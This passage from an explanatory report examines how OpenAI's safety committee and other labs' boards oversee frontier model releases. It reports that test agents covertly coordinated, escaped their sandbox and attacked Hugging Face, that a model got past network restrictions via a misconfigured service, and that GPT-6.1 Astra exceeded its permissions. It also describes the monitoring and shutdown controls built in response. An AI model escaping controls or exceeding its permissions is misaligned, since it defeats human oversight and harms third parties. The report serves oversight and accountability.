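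The committee took its present form in September 2024. The Decoder listed four members at the time: Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat after the events of November 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The attorneys general made the committee's power to halt a release a condition of the recapitalization. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential risk (Fortune (2025)).

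The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company that owns the models. A committee of the company's own board could use that board's powers directly, but the Foundation's committee relies on a contract that OpenAI has not published. If executives ignored an order to hold back a model, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the company's directors, most of whom also sit on the Foundation's board and would be voting on their own removal.

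Even so, the committee has used its power. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether it ever had, according to UNB. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said other models were late because the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a committee of directors can delay the release of one of the most advanced models. OpenAI has not disclosed which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The lack of resistance may mean that the executives respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that barely inconvenienced them.

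### Paul Christiano's appointment and warning

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer at the operating company. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or in evaluating any company's models.

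The appointment gave the Foundation the second independent director that the attorneys general had required, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses it as a public relations move because it came during an uproar over the company's safety record. Public relations may explain the timing, but a company that wanted only good publicity is unlikely to have chosen someone who was about to criticize it.

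On the same day, Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these figures as his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

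He gave two reasons. First, once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement makes these AI researchers better and more numerous, and he thought six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade had. Second, developers train their agents to collect as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to resist human control and hide what they have done. He thought the recent incidents showed that this problem was no longer only theoretical.

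Few directors have said anything like this about a company they were joining. Christiano has no products to sell, and the mission-only rule bars the company's directors from citing investors' losses in reply. But he has only one vote on the committee and one of eleven on the Foundation's board. If the others outvote him, he can have his dissent recorded in the minutes, take the matter to the attorneys general or resign. As a director of the nonprofit, he may also be able to ask a court to enforce its charitable purpose.

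### Who decides at Anthropic, Google and Meta?

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on a model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the second post in 2024. Both men belong to Founder LLC, so they also help to control the shareholder vote.

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged that if a model crossed a set capability threshold, it would not train the model further or release it until the matching safeguards were ready. It withdrew that pledge in the February version and now promises to delay only if it both has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Kaplan told TIME that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models while others went ahead. The company instead publishes safety goals and regular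 reports on the risks of its models.

The board can still order a pause at any time. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold had to wait unless someone changed the rules. Such a model now goes ahead by default, and anyone who wants to stop it has to persuade the executives or the board. The exception for close competition usually applies, because the leading developers are seldom far apart. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, so Anthropic's directors had to agree to give up the pledge.

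The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have less say over a release than the directors they elect. Under the policy, they receive the risk reports, and the board consults them before changing it. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it also promised them notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but an ordinary product launch probably doesn't qualify. Trustees who object to a release have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

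Google's Frontier Safety Framework sends the plan for a model that approaches a dangerous capability to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Alphabet's directors are not part of that procedure. Meta's framework, first published in February 2025, leaves the decision to senior leaders. They are supposed to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk, and to keep a high-risk one inside the company until they have reduced the danger. Meta's board could overrule them, but Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect its directors.

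### What have the companies delayed, limited or cancelled?

The table lists the main cases on public record, with two early releases for comparison. "None known" means no public account mentions a vote. Boards keep their minutes private, so an unreported vote may have taken place.

| Date | Decision | Who took it | Board vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Executives | None; the directors found out afterward |
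| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval | Microsoft | None; OpenAI's directors heard of it from an employee |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI delays two unnamed models | Safety and Security Committee | Formal requests by the committee, according to Kolter's testimony |
| April 2026 | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities | Anthropic | None known |
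| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run until August 28 | OpenAI | None known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra but limits its strongest hacking abilities to a few testers | OpenAI | None known |
| September 2026 | Meta discloses that it delayed its Muse model by several months | Meta; Zuckerberg announced it | None known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | OpenAI | None known |
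| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None known |
| October 2026 | Anthropic discloses that it delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve security | Anthropic | None known |

Developers do hold models back, and some of these decisions were expensive. OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), yet it gave only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced abilities in that field. The concern, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), is that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days after *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's general release, with stronger protections against harmful use.

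The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it meant to deploy (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). It also shut down work that let models run code or reach the internet, and let each project resume only after a separate assessment. OpenAI reported that many Astra projects were still waiting for more secure systems.

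GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a cancelled release. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped plans to launch the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Critics had doubted that a commercial developer would withhold a finished model from paying customers. It would be useful to know whether the committee ordered this or the executives chose it, because only an order from the committee would show that it can impose a costly decision.

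Since October, OpenAI's announcements have mostly been about procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides its precautions among research, internal use and public release. Developers must now also make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI acknowledged that this slows its releases.

The table includes no case of a full board voting to stop a model against its chief executive's wishes. The executives may have agreed with their directors each time, or the directors may never have asked for anything the executives opposed. Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to reveal when and how the committee has used its authority. The company could do that without publishing sensitive test results.

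### Directors depend on executives for information

The two cases from 2022 show how a board with full legal authority can miss a decision. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's models. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without that approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

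Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, apparently described the same episode when she testified in Musk's case. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were low (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed" (Courthouse News).

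Kolter, the committee's chair, has better rights than those directors had, because he may attend the company's board meetings and see all of its safety information. But he has to know what to ask for, and he and his colleagues are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

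A small technical staff that worked only for the committee would help most. Kolter's testimony provides some evidence for this, since the committee's questions alone delayed several models. Directors whose staff read the test data would ask more and better questions.

Directors also need employees who will talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three wrote in a letter to the committee and two other oversight groups that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak said he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out"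 (Business Standard, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust*, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI claims that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter but has given no details (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The committee has a problem either way, because Balesni wrote that he had coordinated his work with board members, and employees who saw him dismissed may now hesitate to contact a director. Written rules on who may tell the committee what would reduce that fear, and the three researchers asked for similar rules on working with outside safety groups.

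Outside evaluators are another source of information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to find out, among other things, whether a model could secretly work against its developers. OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

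thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Past experience suggests that even limited access is worth having. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, revealed how some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That was after the damage, however, and the new program has not run long enough to show whether an evaluator's finding can change a release decision.

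### Harm can happen before anyone decides on a release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. No one had proposed to release them, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed them.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from the company's own disclosures, includes these dates:

- **May 12:** agents begin to use an internal message board to communicate.
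- **June 27:** staff trace suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required."
- **July 4:** the agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs.
- **July 7:** the cyber evaluations resume.
- **July 11:** the attack on Hugging Face begins.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The committee would have had to act within days, and for much of that time the people closest to the problem did not think it was serious.

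A board could require its approval earlier, for example before a large training run or before a test with the usual safeguards switched off. The *Preparedness Framework* partly does this by requiring safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. But the version California can enforce is a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this second document deals mainly with models released outside the company and omits the commitment to stop developing a Critical model.

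Approval in advance cannot catch everything, because a model may do something dangerous halfway through a test that looked safe. A company therefore also needs constant monitoring and a rule about when to stop. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

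The new rule that work should stop if people are unsure matters at least as much as the technology. On June 27 people had already noticed the problem, but they let the test continue because nothing required them to stop it. No board can meet within an hour, but directors can adopt such a rule beforehand and ask for a report each time someone overrides it.

Some evidence suggests that the new system works. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack whose details its engineers already knew, so the result probably makes the system look better than it is.

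A real incident on September 20 is more convincing. A model in training used a misconfigured internet service to get past its network restrictions. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI then stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring shortened the model's time on the internet but did not prevent it from getting access. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

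These results come from OpenAI, so the committee needs someone else to check them. The outside evaluators could do this by staging an escape that the monitoring team does not expect.

### Dismissing the chief executive can cost directors their seats

If executives ignore a board's order, the board's last resort is to dismiss them. The directors who tried this at OpenAI in November 2023 all lost their seats within days, except D'Angelo. Jesse Fried told Gioino in an interview that the directors who cared about safety were all gone. Christiano's appointment three months after that interview has partly made up for their loss.

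Directors face the same danger at Meta, where Zuckerberg has the votes to replace them, and perhaps at Anthropic, if the founders and employees can end the Trust. The chief executive will know that a director who expects to lose such a fight may decide not to start one.

A board is more likely to get its way if it asks for less. An order to delay one model leaves the chief executive in office and doesn't threaten employees' stock, so they have little reason to revolt. OpenAI's record is consistent with this. The board that dismissed Altman lost power within five days, while the committee that twice asked for a delay met no resistance, and Kolter still chairs it. Two cases of unknown size are weak evidence, though, and a permanent ban on the company's best-selling model would be a harder test.

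A board also needs its employees' support, or at least their patience. The threat of mass resignations defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. In 2026, however, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues. This suggests that many would accept a slower release if the directors explained why. But Altman had himself endorsed pacing, so the signatures do not show whom those employees would support if he and the board disagreed.

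Industry-wide rules would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. In an essay on November 30, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed that no developer should pass certain levels of capability without first showing that its safeguards are sufficient (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). They wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Directors would find it easier to stop if they knew that competitors had to stop at the same point, and employees would have less reason to leave for another company. No such standard exists yet, so nobody can say how well it would work.

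Until then, directors can prepare for a confrontation with the chief executive by putting a safety order in writing, attaching an outside evaluator's findings and choosing an interim chief executive who will stay if the staff objects. A chief executive who released a model against a written order would be much easier to dismiss than Altman was in 2023, because the directors could publish the order.
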